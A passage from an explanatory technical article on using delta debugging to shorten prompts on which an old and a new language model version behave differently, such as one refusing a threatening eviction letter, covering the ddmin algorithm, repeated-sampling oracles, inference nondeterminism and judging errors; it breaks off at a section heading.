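# Minimizing prompts that make two versions of a language model behave differently

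## What does it mean to minimize a prompt, and how does delta debugging do it?

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to a text called the prompt. Developers release new versions of their models every few months, and a new version handles some prompts differently from the old one. For example, one version may refuse a request that the other carries out. Prompt minimization automatically shortens such a prompt to a small text on which the two versions still behave differently. The methods come from software engineering, where programmers have used them since about 2000 to shorten inputs that crash a program. The best-known family of these methods is called delta debugging.

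Take an invented case. A landlord sends a model these eight sentences:

1. I own a flat above a bakery and rent it out.
2. The present tenant moved in last spring.
3. My tenant's rent is five weeks late.
4. I would rather write than phone.
5. Please help me with a letter to him.
6. The letter should say that I will change the locks on Friday.
7. Keep it to one page.
8. Sign it from Robert Moss.

The old version writes the letter and the new version declines. This difference depends on sentences 3 and 6, which together make the letter a threat to lock a tenant out of his home over unpaid rent. Without sentence 3, the letter is a notice about new locks, and without sentence 6, it is an ordinary letter to a tenant who owes rent. Both versions write either of those letters. Removing the other six sentences doesn't change what either version does.

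A reader could probably guess this by eye, but prompts in working products can run to many pages. Comparing two versions can also turn up thousands of prompts that get different replies, too many to work through by guessing.

### Why engineers shorten inputs

In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, so they recruited volunteers to cut them down by hand. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) automated this work in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. In one case, printing an 896-line web page crashed the browser. Their method reduced the page to a single line after 57 automatic tests, and a second run over the characters of that line left only the tag `<SELECT>`. The method also reduced the user's 95 key presses and mouse actions to three.

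A short input is easier to pass on and gives the person looking for the fault less to read. *Reducing Failure-Inducing Inputs*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, points out that shortening inputs also exposes duplicates. If many reports shrink to the same few characters, they are probably symptoms of one fault. Likewise, if several hundred prompts all shrink to a debt plus a threat about locks, a reviewer has one change to explain instead of several hundred.

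### The algorithm, step by step

The standard algorithm, ddmin, needs an oracle and an input divided into units. A unit is the smallest piece the algorithm may remove, such as a character, a word, a line or, in the landlord's case, a sentence. The oracle is an automatic test of whether a shortened input still produces the outcome of interest. In the landlord's case, it must run both versions and return "yes" only if the old one writes the letter and the new one declines, which makes it a differential oracle. Zeller and Hildebrandt allow a third answer, "unresolved", for inputs that give no clear result, such as a program fragment that no longer compiles, but ddmin keeps a cut only if the answer is "yes".

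The algorithm starts with the input in *n* = 2 pieces of about equal size and repeats these steps:

1. Test each piece on its own. If one of them still shows the outcome, discard everything else and start again on that piece with *n* = 2.
2. Otherwise test each complement, meaning the input without one of the pieces. If one still shows the outcome, drop the missing piece for good and continue with *n* − 1 pieces (but at least two), so that the pieces keep their size.
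3. Otherwise double *n*, up to the number of units, and go back to step 1.
4. Stop when the pieces are single units and neither step 1 nor step 2 has succeeded.

A piece tested on its own seldom keeps the outcome, but when it does, the prompt gets much shorter. A complement removes less text but is more likely to keep the outcome.

On the landlord's prompt the run goes like this:

| Test | Sentences kept | Do the versions still differ? | What follows |
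|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | no | |
| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | no | cut into four pieces |
| 3 | 1 2 | no | |
| 4 | 3 4 | no | |
| 5 | 5 6 | no | |
| 6 | 7 8 | no | turn to complements |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | yes | drop 1 and 2 |
| 8 | 3 4 7 8 | no | |
| 9 | 3 4 5 6 | yes | drop 7 and 8, then cut into single sentences |
| 10 | 3 | no | |
| 11 | 4 | no | |
| 12 | 5 | no | |
| 13 | 6 | no | turn to complements |
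| 14 | 4 5 6 | no | |
| 15 | 3 5 6 | yes | drop 4 |
| 16 | 3 6 | yes | drop 5 |

Tests 10 and 13 have already shown that neither sentence is enough alone, so the run ends there. The result is "My tenant's rent is five weeks late. The letter should say that I will change the locks on Friday." The run takes sixteen tests only if the program stores its results, because several candidates come up more than once. The sixteen don't include the two checks before the run, that the versions differ on the whole prompt and that they don't differ on an empty one. Every test runs both versions, so sixteen tests require at least thirty-two replies.

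Other descriptions of ddmin order the tests differently, which changes the count. The online chapter *Delta Debugging* tests the complements first, and the code in *The Fuzzing Book* tests only complements and would need twelve tests here. Testing pieces on their own saves tests when one piece is enough. If sentence 6 alone had caused the difference, the 2002 algorithm would have found it in five tests (sentences 1–4, 5–8, 5–6, then 5, then 6). Zeller and Hildebrandt prove a limit of 2 log₂ *n* tests for *n* units when a single unit is responsible and every input that includes it fails. For eight sentences, that limit is six. Halving fails when the trigger is two sentences that are far apart, and the algorithm uses most of the sixteen tests to recover from that.

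### What "minimal" means, and what it costs

The result of ddmin is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single remaining unit loses the outcome. This is true because the algorithm stops only after it has tried removing each remaining unit by itself and none of those removals preserved the outcome.

This is a weaker condition than being the global minimum, the smallest input that works. Finding the global minimum with an oracle alone would require testing every subset of the units. A prompt with eight sentences and 61 words has 254 subsets of sentences, excluding the full prompt and the empty one, and over two billion billion subsets of words.

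The two notions differ when two units can only be removed together. Suppose the landlord's sentence 4 had been "Ignore the next sentence" and his sentence 5 "Do not write any letter". If only sentence 4 is removed, neither version writes anything. If only sentence 5 is removed, sentence 4 applies to the sentence about the locks, so neither version has a threat to object to. Either deletion alone eliminates the difference in behavior, and ddmin stops with four sentences, although sentences 3 and 6 would be enough.

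The gap can be large in program code. In *AutoDiDact*, Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026) ran a byte-level variant of ddmin on a C program of about 95 kilobytes that crashes a compiler. The variant stopped at 45,061 bytes after 232,803 tests. No single remaining byte could be removed without losing the crash, but other reducers brought the same program below 200 bytes.

In the worst case, according to Zeller and Hildebrandt, ddmin takes *n*² + 3*n* tests for *n* units. In the first phase, every test comes back unresolved until the pieces are single units, and the doubling rounds take 4*n* tests in total. In the second, only the last complement succeeds in each round, so the algorithm removes one unit at a time. Each round takes two tests per remaining unit, which adds *n*² − *n* tests. The limit is 88 tests for eight sentences and 3,904 for the 61 words, which is a strong practical argument for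 coarse units when every test means running two models.

Real runs usually stay well below the limit, but they can still take many tests. Delta debugging cut a 755-character C program that crashed the GNU compiler to 188 characters within two tests, then needed more than 700 further tests to reach 77. The number of tests depends heavily on the size of the result, because confirming that *m* units are all necessary takes at least *m* tests. One of the crashes in the 2002 study required 2,121 characters to occur, and the three runs on it took between roughly 10,600 and 18,000 tests.

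For such cases, Zeller and Hildebrandt offer a related algorithm that needs fewer tests than ddmin. It looks for a small difference between a failing input and a passing one by cutting the failing input while enlarging the passing one. On the line of HTML from the Mozilla case, it took seven tests, while ddmin took 26. On the landlord's prompt, if every test gave a clear answer, it would stop after five, having found that adding sentence 3 to sentences 5–8 makes the versions behave differently. That finding is correct, but it doesn't show which of sentences 5–8 matter, so the sixteen-test answer is more useful for explaining a difference.

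### What the algorithm assumes, and what prompts break

ddmin relies on a stable oracle, one that gives the same answer each time it tests the same input. The algorithm never goes back to an input that it has already cut, so one false yes can discard part of the trigger for good. A false no in the last round makes a superfluous sentence look necessary. The Fuzzing Book recommends delta debugging only where the test is deterministic and quick, and Zeller and Hildebrandt left two of their 42 crashes unreduced because they couldn't reproduce them reliably. Language models in ordinary use break this assumption, since they choose their words partly by chance and may decline a prompt once and answer it the next time.

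The other large assumption is monotonicity. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999), which introduced delta debugging, defines it to mean, roughly, that once a set of units causes the failure, no larger set that includes it passes the test. The table above relies on this assumption, since it has the versions differ on every candidate that contains sentences 3 and 6. The assumption may not hold for real prompts. Adding "A court has already granted the eviction" might lead the new version to write the letter, and adding something vile about the tenant might lead the old version to refuse too. Either addition would then remove the difference, which requires one version to write the letter and the other to refuse.

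Delta debugging still guarantees a 1-minimal result when monotonicity fails, because the proof depends only on the last round of deletions. But without monotonicity, the reducer may return something that was harmless in the original input. Zeller and Hildebrandt give the example of a program that fails on any HTML tag without a closing tag. In the input `<A></A><B>`, the failure comes from `<B>`. Delta debugging can cut the text after `<A>` and return `<A>`, which now fails because its closing tag is gone. This is one form of slippage, the drift from the original failure to a different one that the oracle also accepts.

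Zeller's 1999 paper names two further properties that make the search easier. One is consistency, which means that every subset gives a definite test result. Prompts often violate this. For example, a model given only "Keep it to one page. Sign it from Robert Moss" will probably ask which letter the user means, which is neither writing nor declining. The main effect is that the search needs more tests. In the 2002 paper's example, ddmin needs 19 tests to minimize eight units, three of which are necessary, when every partial combination of those three is unresolved.

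The other property is unambiguity, meaning that the failure has only one independent cause. If it has several, ddmin returns one of them. For instance, the Mozilla page contained several `<SELECT>` tags, and the reducer kept one. This hardly matters with a crash, because the programmer fixes the first fault and runs the reducer again. Nobody is going to repair a model between runs, so someone who wants all the triggers in a long prompt has to remove the one already found and reduce what is left. Zeller and Hildebrandt mention this option in passing.

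### How reducers for code keep the input valid

Plain ddmin doesn't use the structure of its input, so it wastes most of its tests when the input is program code. The Fuzzing Book demonstrates this with a program that first rejects anything that isn't valid arithmetic, then fails if the expression contains a pair of brackets. Given the failing expression `1 + (2 * 3)`, delta debugging tries twenty shorter strings, all invalid, and returns the expression unchanged. The chapter's remedy is to replace a branch of the expression's parse tree, the diagram of which parts contain which, with a smaller branch of the same kind. One such replacement gives `(2 * 3)` and another gives `(3)`, both valid.

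Hierarchical delta debugging, which Ghassan Misherghi and Zhendong Su introduced in 2006, applies delta debugging to the parse tree level by level. It tries to delete whole functions before the statements inside them, so it never tests deletions inside something it has already deleted. It needs a grammar for the language. C-Reduce, from 2012, has support for C and C++ built in and rewrites programs in those languages with the help of a compiler's own parser. For other formats, it uses generic edits that delete lines, tokens, or matched brackets from a fixed list of types, with or without the brackets' contents.

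AutoDiDact infers the structure without a grammar or a built-in list, using only the oracle's answers. Kumbhakern and Gopinath explain it with a compiler that crashes on any call to a function named `trace`. The crash persists after inserting a space between `trace` and the bracket that follows, but disappears after inserting one inside the word `trace`. A string that behaves like this space marks the boundaries between tokens, and AutoDiDact finds one by trying strings that recur in the input. It identifies brackets in a similar way, since adding or removing both members of a pair keeps the crash, while adding or removing only one loses it. The reducer then builds a tree from these pairs and runs hierarchical delta debugging on it. In a simulated run on a 49-byte fragment, byte-by-byte deletion used 111 tests, 103 of which produced code that didn't compile, and ended at 36 bytes. Given the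 tokens and the brackets, the reducer reached 25 bytes in 47 tests, and 17 bytes after 15 more in which it shortened a variable name everywhere at once.

On the C program that had defeated byte-level deletion, Kumbhakern and Gopinath compared the methods directly:

| Reducer | Bytes left | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delta debugging on bytes | 45,061 | 232,803 |
| Hierarchical delta debugging, with a C grammar | 182 | 1,902 |
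| C-Reduce, generic edits only | 132 | 8,174 |
| AutoDiDact | 151 | 3,023 |

AutoDiDact found a separator in 75 of the 125 benchmark inputs. On those 75, its results were 83% smaller than byte-level deletion's, and it needed 37% fewer tests. Most of the advantage comes from large files. On files under one kilobyte, its results were 30% smaller, but it needed 1.79 times as many tests.

Little of this transfers to prompts as it stands. The landlord's prompt is about 300 characters long, and AutoDiDact may run up to 300 tests to find a separator before it deletes anything, whereas ddmin on sentences finished after 16 tests. None of the 18 kinds of input in the benchmark is ordinary prose. More fundamentally, the method infers structure from edits that break the input, but a stray character or a split word usually doesn't affect how a language model reads a prompt. AutoDiDact would then probably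 detect no contrast and fall back on bytes.

A compiler rejects nonsense, but a language model replies to it, so a prompt reducer can end up with text that has lost its grammar or meaning and still passes the test. The reducer can treat sentences as units, roughly as it would treat statements in a program, because the writer has already marked where they end. The benchmark's ten XML inputs pose a problem closely related to the landlord's. Their oracle compares two query programs and accepts a candidate only if the programs disagree on it in the affected releases and agree in the repaired ones.

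Probabilistic delta debugging tries to reduce the number of tests by keeping a running estimate of how likely each unit is to be necessary and using these estimates to choose what to delete next. *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) reports that it is faster than ddmin on 76 benchmarks but doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result. The paper also finds that the probabilities behave like counters that only increase, and that a simpler algorithm with plain counters performs equally well. The speed is useful when each test requires two model runs. When little text is left, 1-minimality can be guaranteed with few extra tests by trying to delete each remaining unit in turn and repeating until no unit can be deleted.

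### Cutting the input instead of the change

Delta debugging was first used to search code changes rather than inputs. Zeller's 1999 paper applies it to the changes made between a version of a program that works and a later one that fails. A new release of the GNU debugger no longer worked with a graphical front end that Zeller maintained, and 178,000 lines had changed since the previous release. His program applied subsets of those changes to the old release, ran the failing test on each result, and found one change responsible for the failure within a few hours.

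His paper contains a case with the same structure as the landlord's, in which the third and sixth of eight changes cause a failure only together. The 1999 algorithm finds both in seven tests, less than half of ddmin's sixteen. When neither half of the changes fails by itself, the algorithm searches each half in turn while leaving the other half in place. It never tests the third and sixth changes without the other six, but infers that they suffice, which is correct if the changes are monotone, unambiguous and consistent. Zeller and Hildebrandt later advised against using this version to shorten inputs, because it doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result.

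Training shifts a very large number of a language model's weights together, so the update doesn't come as a list of separate edits, each with its own purpose, as a program's does. This makes it hard to search the update itself, which would be a more direct way to learn what it did than cutting the prompt. One could copy half of the new weights into the old model, but there is little reason to expect the hybrid to behave like a half-updated model, or to work at all. Zeller had a milder version of this problem with code, where many combinations of changes would not compile. He got around it by grouping related changes by file, function or date, but weights have no such labels. A developer who can retrain the model might search the training data instead. Anyone who has only the two finished models can still cut the prompt, if they have a dependable way to tell whether the versions differ on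 what is left.

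## How can a test tell that two versions still differ on a shortened prompt?

The sixteen tests on the landlord's prompt gave clear answers because the example assumed that each version always treats a given prompt the same way. In practice, a version may decline a prompt eight times out of ten. A test therefore has to estimate each version's rate from a small number of replies and compare the two.

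The test starts from a named behaviour, *b*, which in the landlord's case is declining to write the letter. For a shortened prompt *x*, let new(*x*) be the share of the new version's replies that show *b*, and old(*x*) the same share for the old version. The differential oracle accepts *x* if

new(*x*) − old(*x*) ≥ *m*

for some margin *m* that the developer picks in advance. With a margin of 0.5, a prompt passes if the new version declines it 80% of the time and the old version 10% of the time. A prompt with rates of 60% and 40% fails.

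"Declines to write the letter" doesn't specify what the old version does instead. Suppose that after a cut, the old version asks which letter the user means and the new version declines. The formula accepts the cut, even though the original difference was between writing the letter and declining to write it. A developer who cares about this can also require the old version to write the letter.

Methods that compare many replies from two models can suggest candidates for *b*. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes methods that write each difference as a sentence about what one model tends to do and give its frequency in each model. For example, a sentence about repetitive or nonsensical text has a frequency of 88.6% in one model and 7.0% in the other. The same methods missed a fine-tuned model's hidden assumption that its user is a woman, because the assumption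 rarely showed on the 1,000 prompts compared.

### What should the reducer keep?

The formula keeps one particular difference in one direction. A developer could also program the reducer to keep the new version's behaviour, whatever the old version does, or to keep any difference at all. Both alternatives are simpler but can lead the reducer away from the update.

A test that checks only the new version's behaviour needs half as many calls, because it never runs the old version, but it can pass on a prompt where the two versions behave the same. It would give the right answer on the landlord's eight sentences. But suppose he had added "I have locked myself out of my own house" and "Also tell me how to pick a front-door lock", and suppose both versions explain lock-picking only to people who say the door is theirs. On the full prompt, the old version does everything he asks and the new one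 declines because of the threat to the tenant. If a reducer deletes the sentence about being locked out, it can then delete everything else except the lock-picking request. The test still passes because the new version declines that request, but the old version declines it too, so the refusal has nothing to do with the update. *promptmin*, a tool that shortens prompts while a chosen failure persists, has a test of this kind, which is reasonable when there is only one model to debug.

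A test that accepts any difference between the replies loses the original behavior even faster. The first test on the landlord's prompt keeps sentences 1 to 4. Neither version declines them, but one sympathizes about the late rent and the other offers general advice, so the test passes and the reducer discards the half of the prompt that contains the threat. It next keeps sentences 1 and 2, then sentence 1, and after three tests it returns "I own a flat above a bakery and rent it out," which one version calls lovely and the other convenient. The preliminary check on an empty prompt would have given a warning, since the versions probably answer an empty message in different words too.

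For the same reason, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of prompts whenever the model changes and looking for breaches such as weakened refusals, rather than for changed text. Checking a list of behaviours can still allow slippage if the test accepts a difference in any of them. The reducer could start from a difference in refusal and end with a sentence that one version answers in bullet points and the other in prose.

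The direction of the difference matters because one update can change the model's behavior in opposite ways on different prompts. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. On questions from a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by less than one point, while 27.9% of its answers changed. The June versions had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. If an update likewise removes some refusals and adds others, a test that checks only whether exactly one version refuses can allow a prompt that only the new version refuses to be shortened into one that only the old version refuses.

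### How much do updates change replies to fixed prompts?

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, GPT-4 offered an opinion 97.6% of the time in March and 22.1% in June.

Both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the poll questions, but 27% of the opinions changed between them. A model can give a different opinion the second time it is asked, even without an update, so Chen and colleagues ran each version twice. The March version's opinion changed between runs on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so most of the 27% reflects the update.

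Their programming test shows how much can depend on the choice of *b*. In March, 52% of GPT-4's programs ran and passed when submitted as written, but in June only 10% did. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs passed. A reducer with "the program fails" as its *b* would have found prompts that bring out the formatting marks, even though the programming had improved.

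Those versions are three years old, but similar changes still occur. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Finding the affected prompts still seems to require running both versions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines prompts that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong and, as its title indicates, finds no universal signal that predicts them.

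### Why does one version give different replies to one prompt?

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should get the same reply every time.

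A test often fails to tell, because even a single model can give different replies to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of an open model at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on his birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and eight giving "New York City".

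Rounding can make the same model respond differently to the same prompt. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions affects the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the sums can switch which one ranks first, and all the text after it may then differ. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of processors also matter, and that models which reason at length before answering are affected most, because an early difference can change the whole chain of reasoning.

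Researchers still sometimes assume that a model's outputs are deterministic at temperature zero. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* treats its labels as deterministic for this reason, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists regression suites among the tools that wrongly rely on this assumption.

According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding barely moves token probabilities near 0 or 1 but has a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A version that is almost certain to decline will therefore still decline. Results are unreliable for shortened prompts on which declining and writing are about equally likely. A reducer probably produces many of these, since cutting part of a threat from a prompt leaves the model with less reason to decline.

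Developers who run both versions on their own machines can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines that depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, but one test load took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving open models, adopted the same approach. Customers of a hosted model can't replace its routines. Some providers let them fix the random seed, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only the sampling, not the effect of batches.

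Perfectly repeatable replies would give ddmin the consistent test results it needs, but they could still mislead about how much the versions differ. Suppose the first token of the reply decides whether the model refuses, and the token that leads to a refusal has a 51% probability in the new version and 49% in the old. At temperature zero, the new version then refuses every time and the old one never does. Users whose replies are sampled randomly would hardly notice a difference. To measure the difference they experience, the test has to sample several replies from each version at the temperature they use.

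### Repeating each test

The usual remedy is a K-of-N threshold. The program runs a candidate N times and accepts it only if the outcome appears at least K times. Clapp, Bastani and colleagues (2016), in *Minimizing GUI Event Traces*, added this threshold to ddmin for Android apps. They had recordings of 500 random taps and wanted to find the few that lead to a particular screen. Apps don't always respond the same way to the same taps. One food-delivery app opened with a dialog about the user's address on roughly half of its launches, and a tap that works without the dialog can fail with it.

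Their algorithm, ND3MIN, tries pieces and complements as ddmin does, but it replays each candidate up to 20 times and keeps it only if at least 18 replays reach the screen. It cut the recordings to about four taps on average. To test whether the repetition helped, Clapp and colleagues ran ordinary ddmin, with one replay per test, on 28 of the shortened recordings. Ddmin shortened eight of them further, from an average of 8.75 taps to 6.25. However, those eight then reached the screen in an average of only 9.4 replays out of 20, compared with 17.25 before. One went from 11 taps to 10, and its successful replays fell from 18 to one.

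ND3MIN gives up the strict guarantee of a 1-minimal result. If removing one tap lowers the success rate from just above the threshold to just below it, no fixed number of replays can reliably tell the two rates apart. In one case, different runs returned either a five-tap recording or four of those five taps. Over 300 further replays of each, their success rates were about 0.89 and 0.84, both slightly below the intended 0.9.

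*Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) adapts ND3MIN to prompts, and *promptmin* has a K-of-N mode that can require, for example, 3 failures in 5 runs. Both test a single model for failure. To compare two versions, the test needs a minimum number of failures for the new version and a maximum number for the old one.

### What can five runs show?

A simple test runs each version five times on a candidate prompt and accepts the candidate if the new version declines at least four times and the old version at most once. Even if the true rates differ widely, at 0.8 and 0.1, the new version meets its condition with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.737, and the old version meets its own with probability 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.919. Both conditions hold about 68% of the time, so the test rejects almost a third of such candidates, though it should accept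 them.

Suppose both versions decline a candidate half the time, so there is no difference to find. Each condition then holds with probability 6/32, and the candidate passes about 3.5% of the time, which is the worst case for two equal rates. A harmless leftover such as "Keep it to one page", which both versions might decline 5% of the time, passes only about three times in 100,000. False passes are therefore a concern mainly for candidates that both versions decline about half the time, and they become more likely as a run tests more of these. If it tests 18, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.965¹⁸, or just under one half.

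More runs help, as the next table shows. A "good" candidate has true rates of 0.8 and 0.1, and a "balanced" one has a rate of 0.5 for both versions. The landlord's run needs four acceptances, so the table includes the chance that four good candidates all pass.

| Runs per version | New version declines at least | Old version declines at most | Calls per test | A good candidate passes | Four good candidates all pass | A balanced candidate passes | At least one of 18 balanced candidates passes |
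|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 68% | 21% | 3.5% | 47% |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 | 87% | 57% | 3.0% | 42% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 40 | 91% | 69% | 0.3% | 6% |

Before the last round, wrongly rejecting a deletion is less harmful than wrongly accepting one, because ddmin may get another chance to delete the same sentence as part of a smaller piece.

A simpler rule could use only the gap between the versions, accepting a candidate if the new version declines at least three more times than the old one. With five runs of each version, this rule would pass 82% of good candidates and 5.5% of balanced ones. It is closer to the formula at the start of this section, but it wrongly accepts more candidates. Neither rule handles medium-sized differences well. A candidate with true rates of 0.6 and 0.3 passes the four-and-one test 18% of the time, so a reducer can replace a strong difference with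 a weak one without any obvious test error.

A difference is much easier to detect when the two versions' rates are far apart. With true rates of 0.95 and 0.02, a good candidate passes the five-run test 97% of the time. It is therefore worth measuring both rates carefully on the full prompt before cutting anything, and choosing a different prompt if they are close.

At ten calls per test, the landlord's sixteen tests and the two checks before them take 180 calls. For his 61 words as separate units, ddmin's worst case of 3,904 tests would take 39,040. Stopping each test once its outcome is certain saves many calls. Two non-refusals from the new version are enough to reject a candidate, because four refusals out of five are no longer possible. Accepting a candidate takes four refusals from the new version and four non-refusals from the old one. If each version always gave the same kind of reply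 to a given prompt, the landlord's twelve rejections would take two calls each and his four acceptances eight each, for a total of 56 instead of 160. Clapp and colleagues stop early in the same way and also run the most promising candidates first.

### Why the final prompt needs fresh replies

The reducer keeps a candidate when its replies happen to differ enough to pass the test, so those replies tend to exaggerate the difference. A balanced candidate that passes has at least four refusals from one version and at most one from the other. Its ten replies therefore show a gap of at least 60 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

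If the reducer accepts a prompt on which the versions don't differ, its later tests can't reveal the error. Hardly any further cut will pass, so it soon stops and reports that no remaining sentence can be removed, just as it does at the end of a correct run.

Clapp and colleagues faced the same problem with a stricter test. Given the success rates in earlier experiments, a recording that passed 18 of 20 replays had a more than 95% chance of having a true success rate of at least 85%. But a run makes many decisions with this test, and after 20 of them, a simple lower bound on the chance that the result is still that reliable falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They therefore replayed each final recording 20 more times. Of the 98 results in their two main sets of experiments, 90 again succeeded at least 18 times, and the worst succeeded seven times.

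A prompt reducer should do the same, using new replies from both versions. With twenty runs of each and the rule in the bottom row of the table, a balanced prompt would pass only 0.3% of the time. If the prompt fails, the developer can go back through the earlier, longer candidates until one passes. Each extra candidate is another chance to pass by luck, so the one that passes should be retested on another set of new replies. It is also worth repeating the last single-sentence deletions with more runs, in case a deletion was wrongly rejected and an unnecessary sentence stayed in the prompt. For the landlord's two sentences, this means two more tests.

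The test also needs checking. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. For a reducer, this means running the oracle on the candidates from a real run, with the old version on both sides. Any candidate it accepts is a false positive, so the number accepted shows how often noise alone passes the test.

### When the judge makes mistakes

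The test has to decide whether each reply shows *b*. Chen and colleagues labelled the replies to their sensitive questions by hand, which is impractical when a reducer produces hundreds of replies. The alternatives are to search for phrases such as "I can't help with that" or to use a second language model as a judge, but both methods make mistakes.

Judging errors that affect both versions equally make the difference between them look smaller. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of refusals and mislabels 10% of other replies as refusals. True refusal rates of 0.8 and 0.1 then appear as 0.74 and 0.18. The judge's bias partly cancels out, as Kaplan argues it should in any comparison of a model before and after a change, but the gap still shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56. In the five-run test, this lowers a good candidate's chance of passing from 68% to 48%. In Kaplan's experiments, the model's own variability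 caused more noise than the judge did, so collecting more answers improved precision more than a better judge would have.

The bias doesn't cancel if the judge treats the two versions differently. This can easily happen with refusals. GPT-4's refusals were a paragraph of explanation in March 2023 but a single apologetic sentence by June. A judge that detects only the short form would label only the June version as refusing, when both do. A developer can guard against this by reading a sample of replies from each version and counting the judge's errors on each.

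The judge may also change during the work. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated another model's output. GPT-4o had a strong measured influence on that model's preferences in all eight runs in May, but no measured influence in any of the eight runs in June, even though the procedure and the dated model name were the same. The paper attributes this to a silent update. This is an inference from a single case, but the possibility of such an update is a good reason to store every reply and have one judge label both versions' replies in the same session.

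### Keeping everything else equal

A differential oracle compares two model versions, so a difference it detects can be attributed to the version only if everything else is the same. Both versions need the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's text), tools, temperature and length limit. Chen and colleagues left the system prompt at its default. If a provider changes that default along with the model, the comparison measures changes to the whole service rather than to the model alone.

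How much a model reasons before answering can affect its behaviour as much as which version it is. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on good advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A test that ran the old version with reasoning and the new one without could report a difference that the update didn't cause, and a test that ran both with reasoning could miss a real difference.

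A fixed model name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may put a new version behind an existing name, and that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each reply to help customers notice such changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a change under a Claude model name that the provider documents as a fixed snapshot. The model began to refuse two veterinary questions it had previously answered. In June it reasoned before answering in only 59% of runs, but it reasoned in every run under the settings the researchers later used to restore its earlier behaviour. The paper advises recording the date of every reply as well as the model's name.

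In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every chatbot's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The order of the questions also changed from one day to the next, so the larger difference may come from the order rather than the date. Either would spoil a comparison that ran the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday. A reducer avoids this by sending each candidate to both versions within the same few minutes.

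## What goes wrong when single words are deleted?

The run on the landlord's prompt stopped at two sentences, 19 words in total. To get a shorter result, a developer can run ddmin again with each word as a unit, which might leave "rent late change locks". The new version may still decline this prompt and the old one may still write a letter, but it is less clear what the four words explain, because deleting words can change a text in three ways besides shortening it.

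| Effect of the deletion | Before | After | When the oracle returns "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grammar breaks | My tenant's rent is five weeks late. | Tenant's rent five weeks late. | Only if a version can no longer follow the request |
| The meaning changes | I will not change the locks. | I will change the locks. | Only if the new meaning removes the difference |
| The text stops resembling the training data | The letter should say that I will change the locks on Friday. | say that change on | Only if the versions happen to treat it alike |

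The oracle tests only replies, so it doesn't directly catch any of these problems. Broken grammar often does little harm by itself, because people leave out small words in notes and search queries, and training data contains plenty of both. If a version can't make sense of the shortened prompt, it will probably reply with a request for clarification, and the oracle will then usually reject the deletion.

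Deletions that change the meaning are harder to catch. Suppose the landlord had also written "I will not cut off his heating." Deleting "not" doesn't affect the threat about the locks, so the versions still differ and the reducer keeps the cut. Because the prompt now contains two threats, the reducer can then delete the sentence about the locks. The final prompt contains the late rent and a threat to cut off the heating, which the landlord had ruled out. This is slippage, as in the HTML example. Deleting a clause that makes a request harmless, such as "if the court allows it", can have the same result.

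Deleting single words can also leave text that resembles nothing in the training data, such as "say that change on". Developers have had little reason to shape a model's replies to such text, so those replies may depend on accidents of training. Two versions could then reply differently even though nobody meant to change anything relevant. Most of the evidence on such text comes from models much smaller than today's.

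### Questions of one word

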